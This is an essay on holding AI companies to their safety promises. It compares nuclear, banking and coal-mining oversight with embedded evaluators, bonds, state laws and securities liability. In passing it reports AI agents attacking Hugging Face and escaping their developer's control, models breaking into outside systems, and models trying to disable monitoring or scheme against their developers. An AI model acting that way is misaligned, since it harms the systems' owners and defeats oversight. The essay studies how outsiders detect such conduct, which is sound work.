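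The NRC closed the Peach Bottom nuclear plant after learning that operators had sometimes left the control room unattended and slept on duty. Stello (1988) reported this to the NRC's commissioners in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*. The NRC learned of it from six General Electric engineers, whom Philadelphia Electric had hired in late 1986 to work alongside each shift and make the operators more professional. The engineers told managers what they saw, and when that changed nothing, they told the NRC.

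INPO had raised the plant's grade less than six months before the shutdown. Its inspectors had correctly identified weak management and careless staff but missed the worst conduct, probably because operators behave better when they expect a visit. People who were there on every shift did see it, but the operators kept one of the engineers away from the controls and threw out an inspector from the company's own quality department. Pate thought the operators' resentment of the outsiders had probably made their behaviour worse.

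After the shutdown, INPO asked Philadelphia Electric to share its internal investigation. The company refused at first, and agreed only after Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts. The records made a stack of paper about seven inches high. Witnesses described operators playing video games, having rubber band fights and, on one occasion, all sleeping in the control room at once.

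Pate blamed the company's leaders more than the operators. In his January letter he called the conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He asked Philadelphia Electric to give copies to NEIL, the plant's co-owners, the NRC and every member of its own board. INPO could not give orders to any of these recipients, but between them they could withdraw the plant's insurance, demand compensation, keep the plant closed or replace its managers.

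The government also applied pressure. At a meeting in September 1987, the NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, gave the executives what a spokesman called his strongest "tongue-lashing", according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). At a later meeting, recorded in an NRC transcript, Zech said the company's management had failed to correct the operators' inattention.

Within months of Pate's letter, Austin and Everett had left. The company revised its restart plan to include his recommendations on strengthening the normal chain of management and changing the corporate culture, according to a document summary from the NRC (2020). The plant reopened in 1989.

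The closure hurt the company much more than the $1.25 million fine the NRC proposed. The two reactors could produce about 2,100 megawatts. If they would otherwise have run at 60% of capacity, and replacement electricity cost just one cent more per kilowatt-hour, the company and its co-owners lost about $110 million a year.

American reactors have become much more reliable since INPO began. They produced less than 60% of their maximum output in 1980 and have produced around 90% since the early 2000s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules and operators gained experience. Both INPO and the NRC missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid. INPO keeps its evaluations confidential, so outsiders can't easily judge its work.

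In his September essay, Amodei wrote that every frontier AI company should act as if the Hugging Face attack "had happened to them". Insurance and law gave nuclear operators a financial reason to treat each other's accidents that way. AI companies have less reason to, because they compete with each other and may win customers when a rival has an accident. Anthropic raised $93.5 billion from the public four months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

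A law could give AI companies a shared interest in safety by making each pay for part of the damage that any of them causes. They would then have reason to inspect each other and to exclude careless companies from the insurance pool. But inspectors from rival companies would learn commercial secrets, so the companies might prefer to jointly fund an inspection body with its own staff.

### Supervisors who work inside banks

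Amodei cites banking as the precedent for embedded evaluators. American regulators assign permanent teams of supervisors to the largest banks, and some work in the banks' offices. The supervisors read internal reports and question managers throughout the year. They can issue confidential warnings, and their agencies can fine a bank, remove its managers or restrict its business.

In February 2018, after Wells Fargo's employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017. The limit was to last until the bank improved its governance and controls, and the Federal Reserve lifted it in June 2025. An outside body decided when Wells Fargo's safeguards were good enough for it to grow, which is close to what a legal pacing rule would do to an AI company.

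Supervisors who spend years with the same bankers may come to see risks as the bankers do, or may hope to work for the bank one day. In 2009 David Beim, a professor at Columbia University, reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York at its president's request and found its supervisors too deferential to banks. In 2012 the New York Fed fired Carmen Segarra, an examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs. She said her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding about the bank's policy on conflicts of interest, and she later released secret recordings of meetings. The New York Fed denied that her findings were the reason she was fired. A court dismissed her lawsuit without deciding who was right.

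Regulators try to limit capture by reassigning lead supervisors to a different bank after about five years. For a year after senior examiners leave government, federal law also bars them from working for a bank they supervised. Such rules reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but they also remove people who have learned how a complicated bank works.

Silicon Valley Bank's failure shows that supervisors can see a problem and still act too slowly. The bank's assets roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021, and it invested heavily in long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank failed the next day.

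The Federal Reserve published its own review that April. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. In August 2022 supervisors lowered its governance rating and began drafting a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement action, to require improvements. The bank collapsed before they finished. The review blamed the bank's managers first, but it also found that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses as it grew, and had not done enough to make it fix those they found. It attributed these supervisory failings partly to looser rules after 2018 and a policy change that led staff to gather more evidence before acting.

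The bank's chief executive also sat on the board of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which supervised it, until the day the bank failed. This shows how close a regulator and the companies it oversees can become, but not that he influenced his supervisors, because directors of regional Federal Reserve banks have no formal role in supervision.

Slow examinations would be a greater problem in AI than in banking. A bank examination can occupy up to a dozen people for six to twelve weeks, according to the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), a research centre at the London School of Economics. Examinations follow a fixed procedure, which makes it hard to cut corners but also stops supervisors from handling small problems faster than large ones. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 seven weeks apart, so an examination that began with the first release could have ended after the second.

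### Money posted before mining begins

A surface coal mine can leave bare hillsides and polluted streams, and its owner may have no money left when the coal runs out. Since 1977, federal law has required companies to post a reclamation bond before getting a permit. The regulator estimates what it would have to pay to restore the land if the company didn't, and the company must guarantee that amount.

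The company can deposit cash or other assets, or buy a surety bond, which commits an insurer to pay if the company does not. It gets its guarantee back in stages. With a $10 million bond, it can recover up to $6 million after it has refilled and reshaped the land. It can recover some of the rest once plants are growing, but the regulator keeps enough to replant if they die. The company gets the last part back only after at least five years of care, or ten in dry regions.

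The bond deters companies from abandoning mines and pays for restoring the land if they do. The regulator doesn't need to judge a company's sincerity or find money after a bankruptcy, because the company has to provide the guarantee before it mines any coal.

The law also allowed an exception called self-bonding, in which a financially strong company could guarantee the work with little more than its own promise to pay. This saved it the cost of a surety bond, but the guarantee depended on the company staying solvent. In 2015 and 2016, as demand for coal fell, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy all filed for bankruptcy. Together they had more than $2 billion in self-bonds.

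Regulators then had little leverage, because demanding a proper bond at once might lead the company to close its mines and stop restoring them. Wyoming accepted a $61 million priority claim against Alpha, about 15% of the $411 million self-bond it replaced. The three companies later emerged from bankruptcy and largely replaced their self-bonds with stronger guarantees, so the public avoided most of the possible loss. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, recommended that Congress end self-bonding.

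Self-bonding failed because the conditions in which a coal company was most likely to abandon its mines also left it unable to pay for their cleanup. AI companies' public promises have a similar weakness, since they are backed mainly by the companies' reputations. A company would be most tempted to break its promise when it was falling behind its competitors, and its reputation might be worth little by then.

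### What a bond for AI would need

An AI company could likewise post a bond that it would forfeit if it broke a safety promise. But the bond could not cover the damage from a catastrophe. The botnet Amodei warned of might alone do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, and no payment could undo mass death. The company would therefore have to forfeit the bond for breaking a rule, before any harm occurred.

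A bond works only if others can establish a breach. An inspector can see whether a mining company has refilled a pit, but nobody can yet tell by inspecting a model whether it is safe. A bond could instead cover conduct that leaves records, such as starting a large training run before evaluators have approved its security, or using a new model in capabilities research during a waiting period.

Someone also has to hold the bond and judge whether the company has broken its commitments. If forfeited money went to a regulator or a rival, the recipient would have a reason to find or allege breaches. Amazon and Google would be poor judges of Anthropic, because they own large stakes in it and sell it computing power. A bank with no shares in the company could hold the bond and follow the ruling of an independent panel, and any forfeited money could go to a fund for victims of AI accidents. Patell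 and Guest worry that a state with powerful AI might seize its deposit back by force. Courts make that less of a concern with a company, at least while the company is weaker than the state.

The bond must also be large enough to make cheating unprofitable. Suppose a company could gain $2.1 billion (the high estimate for Anthropic's delay, before any growth in sales) by secretly skipping a six-week delay. If outsiders had a 50% chance of detecting the breach, the bond would have to exceed $4.2 billion. With a $5 billion bond, a company that cheated would lose $2.5 billion on average. A company that kept its promise would lose only what the money could have earned elsewhere, or $250 million a year at a 5% annual return.

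This difference makes a bond better evidence than an ordinary sacrifice of the same size, because a bond costs a company little if it means to keep its word and a lot if it doesn't. Anthropic could afford a $5 billion bond, which is about 4% of the money it had on hand.

However, the gain from cheating could grow quickly. If it rose tenfold to $21 billion, the bond would have to exceed $42 billion. Patell and Guest suggest that the amount in escrow could rise over time. A company could also post its own shares, whose value would rise with the company's, but their price might collapse in the scandal that led to the forfeiture. Shares would therefore be a stronger deterrent for a company that expected to win the race than for one that feared bankruptcy. Perhaps no sum would deter a company that believed victory would give it control of the most powerful technology ever built.

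If the contract sets a date for returning the company's money, the company can wait until then and break its promise the next day. Patell and Guest propose that a state leave AI chips in escrow indefinitely, in a place it doesn't control, and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips after a breach. A similar arrangement for a company might also make a breach harder, because a company that needed those chips for a forbidden training run could not finish it once the holder had switched them off.

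### Which conditions AI companies meet

| | Promise | Breach | Detector | Penalty | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | To run reactors to agreed standards | Poor operation or management | INPO, the NRC and people on site | Worse insurance terms, loss of the operating licence | INPO raised Peach Bottom's grade while its operators were sleeping |
| Banking | To control financial risks | Unsafe practices, or warnings left unanswered | Supervisors assigned to the bank | Fines, removal of managers, limits on growth | Silicon Valley Bank collapsed with 31 open findings |
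| Coal mining | To restore the land | Unrestored land | State and federal inspectors | Loss of the bond | Self-bonds lost their backing when companies went bankrupt |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Not to use a new frontier model to improve later ones for 14 days | Using it for such research too early | Anthropic's staff, and evaluators if they have access | None stated | Too new to have one |

The wait comes closer to a binding commitment than most of the companies' other promises, because it specifies an action and a number of days. But it exempts safety research, and work that makes a model more reliable might also make it more capable. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research. The blog makes the same complaint about the pretraining delay, since nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when training starts.

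Anthropic has made some progress on detection. Amodei wrote in November that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators. Such evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow, according to a passage from his September essay in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. But the General Electric engineers at Peach Bottom could make similar checks, and their reports changed nothing until they reached an agency that could close the plant.

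Amodei wants the law to create such an agency. Under his proposals, the authorities could stop a company from training, releasing or internally using a model that posed an unacceptable risk, and could extend the 60-to-90-day wait. Companies would also remain liable for damage caused by carelessness even if they had followed the safety rules, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The proposals would give outsiders control over some decisions and make a breach more expensive, but only if Congress acts.

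In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Amodei relies partly on what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy each other's good practices to attract staff and customers. TheZvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that even Anthropic's practices are "woefully inadequate", so copying them would not be enough. The Peach Bottom case gives both critics some support, because the plant's owner belonged to an organisation for sharing good practice and heard from it for more than two years before the NRC stepped in.

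Anthropic could add a penalty without waiting for Congress by signing a contract that puts $5 billion in escrow and lets an independent panel decide whether the company has kept to its 14-day wait. In his November essay, Amodei wrote only that Anthropic hoped to formalise its voluntary steps over time.

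## Outside evaluators and legal penalties for false statements

An escrow contract with a $5 billion penalty would still work only if someone noticed a breach and a panel could determine what the company had promised. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work inside their offices, and California sued OpenAI over its safety assurances. Evaluators and courts both have difficulty because many of the companies' statements are too vague to prove wrong.

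### Claims precise enough to check

In 2020 Miles Brundage, then a researcher at OpenAI, and dozens of co-authors proposed ways for AI developers to make "verifiable claims", statements precise enough that evidence could count against them. They argued that published ethical principles were not enough, because outsiders could not tell whether a developer followed them. They suggested outside audits, rewards for people who find faults, a shared record of incidents, and logs that would let auditors reconstruct how a developer built a system.

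Brundage now leads AVERI, an auditing institute that launched in January 2026. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI's founding framework had 47 co-authors and defined four levels of assurance. These range from a short audit of one system to continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, thinks the talk of auditing is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies' statements about losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions.

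If a company claims that it keeps its agents under control and an evaluator finds ten escapes, the company could reply that it contained them all. A claim that agents try to disable monitoring in fewer than one in 1,000 internal sessions would be easier to test, because the evaluator could check a random sample for attempts. If the true rate were one in 1,000, a sample of 3,000 sessions would have only about a 5% chance of containing no attempts, so finding none would be good evidence for the claim. The evaluator would still need a reliable way to recognise an attempt.

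Cotra wants evaluators to behave more like scientists, investigating open questions and publishing as much of their evidence as they can. Companies could then copy each other's safety methods, which they find hard to share in private. Outside scientists, who would suffer from a catastrophe but gain little from faster progress, could judge the evidence and spot evaluators who were too friendly to the companies or not very good. The proposal would give more scope to organisations like Cotra's own, METR, but it would also expose METR's mistakes.

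OpenAI has agreed to something like this with Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert human control, that demanding tests do not provoke them to try, that they have not tried during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. A single documented attempt would disprove the third claim. The fourth is much harder to check, because evaluators can't examine attempts that nobody noticed.

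### The evaluators and who pays them

When Amodei promised in September to admit evaluators with employee-like access, Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic soon named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had begun to receive employee-like access. OpenAI named four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

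| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Model abilities, resistance to attack and intended behaviour | Has other business with Anthropic |
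| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers | OpenAI approves which staff it may interview |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers less than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

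Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the redacted material.

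Anthropic wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in a company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture, which evaluates Anthropic, is too large to depend on one client. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the evaluation and that the two have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess.

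METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations. AI companies give it access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Transluce takes no payment for its work at OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. Unpaid evaluators may still fear losing access, because Anthropic and OpenAI decide who gets it.

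### How close the access came to an employee's

OpenAI's arrangements do not meet Altman's pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site from early December, with access to a handful of models, selected internal tests and many records of earlier runs. Transluce says this is "not comparable" to employee-like access. It can request more access and will report publicly which requests OpenAI refused.

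Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts them, the six must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said employees help an evaluator find its blind spots.

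Apollo can publish information from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi points out that none of the four assessments addresses an embedded evaluator's main job, checking whether the company follows its own safety practices.

Three safety researchers recently fired by OpenAI called the plan a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, had seen evaluators negotiating for small improvements in access and had asked his colleagues why they were negotiating at all after Altman's public promise. According to thezvi, OpenAI said it fired the three over improper sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. They may hold a grudge, but they know what OpenAI employees can see. Their firing could make other employees wary of talking to the evaluators.

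OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Its terms for evaluators have improved since June, when its communications and legal team had to approve what METR (2026) published about the model GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo and Transluce now control their own conclusions, and OpenAI can request redactions. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI would not have the final say over so much of what an independent investigation covers. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

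By early December, Anthropic had nearly kept its promise with one evaluator, while OpenAI had not kept its promise with any. thezvi thinks neither company has delivered everything that "employee-like" implies, and blames their wish to protect intellectual property more than bad faith. The length of a visit also matters, since periodic inspectors at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant missed the sleeping operators whom engineers working every shift had seen.

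### What METR found at Anthropic

A METR review that began before the embedded programme has already shown what outsiders can find. In its public risk report that August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its own research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less confident in the unpublished version, which put the central estimate just below 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

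Under its safety framework, Anthropic makes special promises about models that could produce two years of AI progress in one year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall, which someone with only that version could not have discovered.

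METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but the plausible range is about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't do much to narrow that range.

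Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, and the second is a real safety argument. But they also apply to nearly all evidence about recursive self-improvement, so the public may have to rely on evaluators' judgment about one of the dangers that worry Amodei most.

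Anthropic allowed METR to publish these findings two weeks before its shares began trading. An investor could easily welcome the news that the company was improving its models twice as fast, so the disclosure was not clearly an admission against interest.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to maintain internal safety controls, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for the subject. The Accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

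The Accord extended the idea of outside checks to Meta and xAI, which scored far below Anthropic and OpenAI in the July safety index. But its terms are so loose that a company can meet them while breaking a stronger promise. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said its four assessments supported its commitments under the Accord. thezvi thinks this is plausibly true, but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier pledge of employee-like access.

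Nobody can sue a company for ignoring the Accord, but a company that falsely told the public it was complying might break ordinary laws against deceiving consumers.

### Laws against misleading statements

The law most relevant to the companies' warnings is California's SB 53, in force since January 2026. It bars developers of the most powerful models from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risks of those models or how they manage those risks. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and tell the truth about whether it does. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

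The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law's ban on false statements covers exaggeration as well as false reassurance. A company could break it by inventing a frightening test result to impress investors or by hiding a real one. But the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, which protects almost any honest prediction.

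Anthropic's phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" shows how hard it would be to prove a violation. The company's central estimate was below 2, so it could argue that the wording was reasonable. A prosecutor would have to show that leaving out the doubts made the statement materially misleading, and would need the private report to do so.

Companies also partly control which of their promises the law enforces. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company can therefore keep its legally binding duties narrower than its public ambitions.

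SB 53 requires a company to describe how it uses outside assessors, but does not require it to use any. In Illinois, SB 315 adds a requirement for an outside audit. How much an audit reveals depends on who chooses the auditor and what standard the auditor applies. thezvi doubts that anyone knows how to write requirements for a risk report that a determined company could not game, and auditors would have the same trouble judging one.

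New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days for incidents that pose no imminent danger to life. New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, including a false statement, and up to $3 million for later ones.

SB 53's incident rules have a large gap. A loss of control generally counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so whether a similar attack would count could depend on whether the model was judged to have deceived its developer in this way.

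### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over that attack, and the title page of the complaint cites older laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experiments were under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

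The case supports the view that warnings make a poor legal defence. The attorney general cites OpenAI's nearly ten years of warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks as evidence that the attack was foreseeable. The state calls the company's reassurance misleading, not its warnings. When a company warns of a danger and then claims to have it under control, a court can test that claim.

California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct it is suing over, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI said in response that the state was singling it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

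The unfair practices law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation but sets no overall limit. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, based on roughly 240,000 violations. If a court counted a misleading assurance to a million users as a million violations, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 billion.

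### Protection for employees who report

An employee may be the only person who can tell an evaluator or prosecutor that a statement is false. SB 53 forbids retaliation against certain staff who report a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the authorities or to someone inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

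This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. An engineer who came across a hidden test result by chance might have to rely on more general laws, which mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and building a dangerous model may be legal. SB 53 also does not protect disclosures to journalists, so it would have offered little to the employees who spoke to Axios in November.

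Anthropic's listing also brought its staff under a federal law that protects employees of public companies who report suspected securities fraud. If their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the Securities and Exchange Commission can pay them 10% to 30% of the money it collects. On a $1 billion penalty, that would be $100 million to $300 million, well above the $44 million average holding at Anthropic. However, the reward applies only to lies that mislead investors, so an employee who reports a danger to the public may not qualify.

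### What the stock-market filing is worth

A company that sells shares to the public must file a registration statement. If the statement contains a material falsehood, or omits a fact needed to keep it from being misleading, people who bought those shares can sue for their losses without having to show that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and underwriters can also be liable unless they investigated with reasonable care.

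Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares at $83. If the discovery of a falsehood cut the price to $60, buyers would lose $23 a share, or about $25.9 billion in total. Actual damages could be much lower, because buyers must trace their shares to the offering and the company can argue that something else caused the fall. The table compares this total with the other penalties, using Anthropic's revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

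| Penalty | Amount | Time Anthropic would take to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 16 minutes |
| RAISE Act, a repeat violation | $3 million | 48 minutes |
| California's unfair practices law, a million violations | $2.5 billion | 28 days |
| Shareholders' losses in the example | $25.9 billion | 288 days |

Even if detection were certain, an SB 53 fine would be a weak deterrent to a company that could gain hundreds of millions of dollars from a false statement. The fine might matter more as an official finding of dishonesty, which customers and shareholders could use.

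Shareholders' lawsuits are a much bigger threat, but they push companies toward disclosing more dangers. Investors who lose money can sue because a company left out a danger. They have little reason to sue over an exaggerated warning, since it would have lowered the price they paid. A cautious lawyer therefore adds every danger that anyone might later mention, which helps to explain why the risk section of Anthropic's filing runs to 93 pages.

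Much of that section protects Anthropic more than it informs readers. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company wrote that it could not guarantee that its safeguards would be adequate or that it would correctly identify the abilities it should restrict. Every AI developer could truthfully write the same. Boston 25 News reports that Anthropic also warned that a serious incident at any frontier company could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, which is probably true but describes a risk to the value of its shares.

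Other passages are more useful because they are specific. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had broken into outside systems. It had a legal reason to do so, because courts have held that a company can mislead investors by presenting a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit against Google's parent company, Alphabet, which had repeated general warnings about security without mentioning a flaw it had already found.

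The most informative passage may be the one on strategy. In thezvi's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop" by using AI to build better AI, and the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do so. A month later Amodei, its chief executive, called full recursive self-improvement dangerous and ill-advised. The two statements are compatible if people stay involved in building Anthropic's AI, but investors have learned that the company's business depends on getting close to the danger he describes.

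The law is less strict about statements of opinion than about statements of fact. Under a 2015 Supreme Court decision, a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not false just because it turns out to be wrong, but it can mislead if the company omits important facts about its basis. A claim such as "we believe AI can be built safely" could therefore expose Anthropic to liability if its own tests suggested otherwise and it withheld the results from investors.

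### Who could stop a profitable project

Anthropic and OpenAI each have an unusual body that is supposed to put the company's mission ahead of profit. Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares and help choose the company's directors. The Trust has no direct authority over training runs, but the directors can overrule or replace the chief executive.

For now, Anthropic's founders have more power than the Trust. thezvi concludes from the filing that the founders will largely run the company through a special class of share, and that they and employees together can overrule the Trust. The Trust would take control only after enough founders had left. Until then, it probably could not stop a profitable project that the founders wanted.

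The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints the directors of OpenAI's business. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the company to restructure in 2025, they obtained 20 concessions. The most important, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has criticised the restructuring, requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they make decisions about safety and security. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt the release of a model. On paper this power is stronger than the Trust's, but the Foundation and the business had almost the same directors when the restructuring took effect.

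Neither the Trust nor the Foundation is publicly known to have stopped a profitable project. As far as outsiders can tell, the companies' managers initiated the pauses of 2026, but a board that had pressed for one in private would have left no public record.

The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit tested their power over management in November 2023, when they removed Altman and said he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and many of them stood to gain from a planned sale of shares. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. The dispute was about Altman, not a model, but directors who tried to cancel a valuable model could face a similar revolt.

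The committee will soon have better evidence than the public. Transluce will give the committee its unredacted findings, including those about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If the findings are alarming, the committee can block a release, and it could tell the public that it had done so without revealing the company's secrets.
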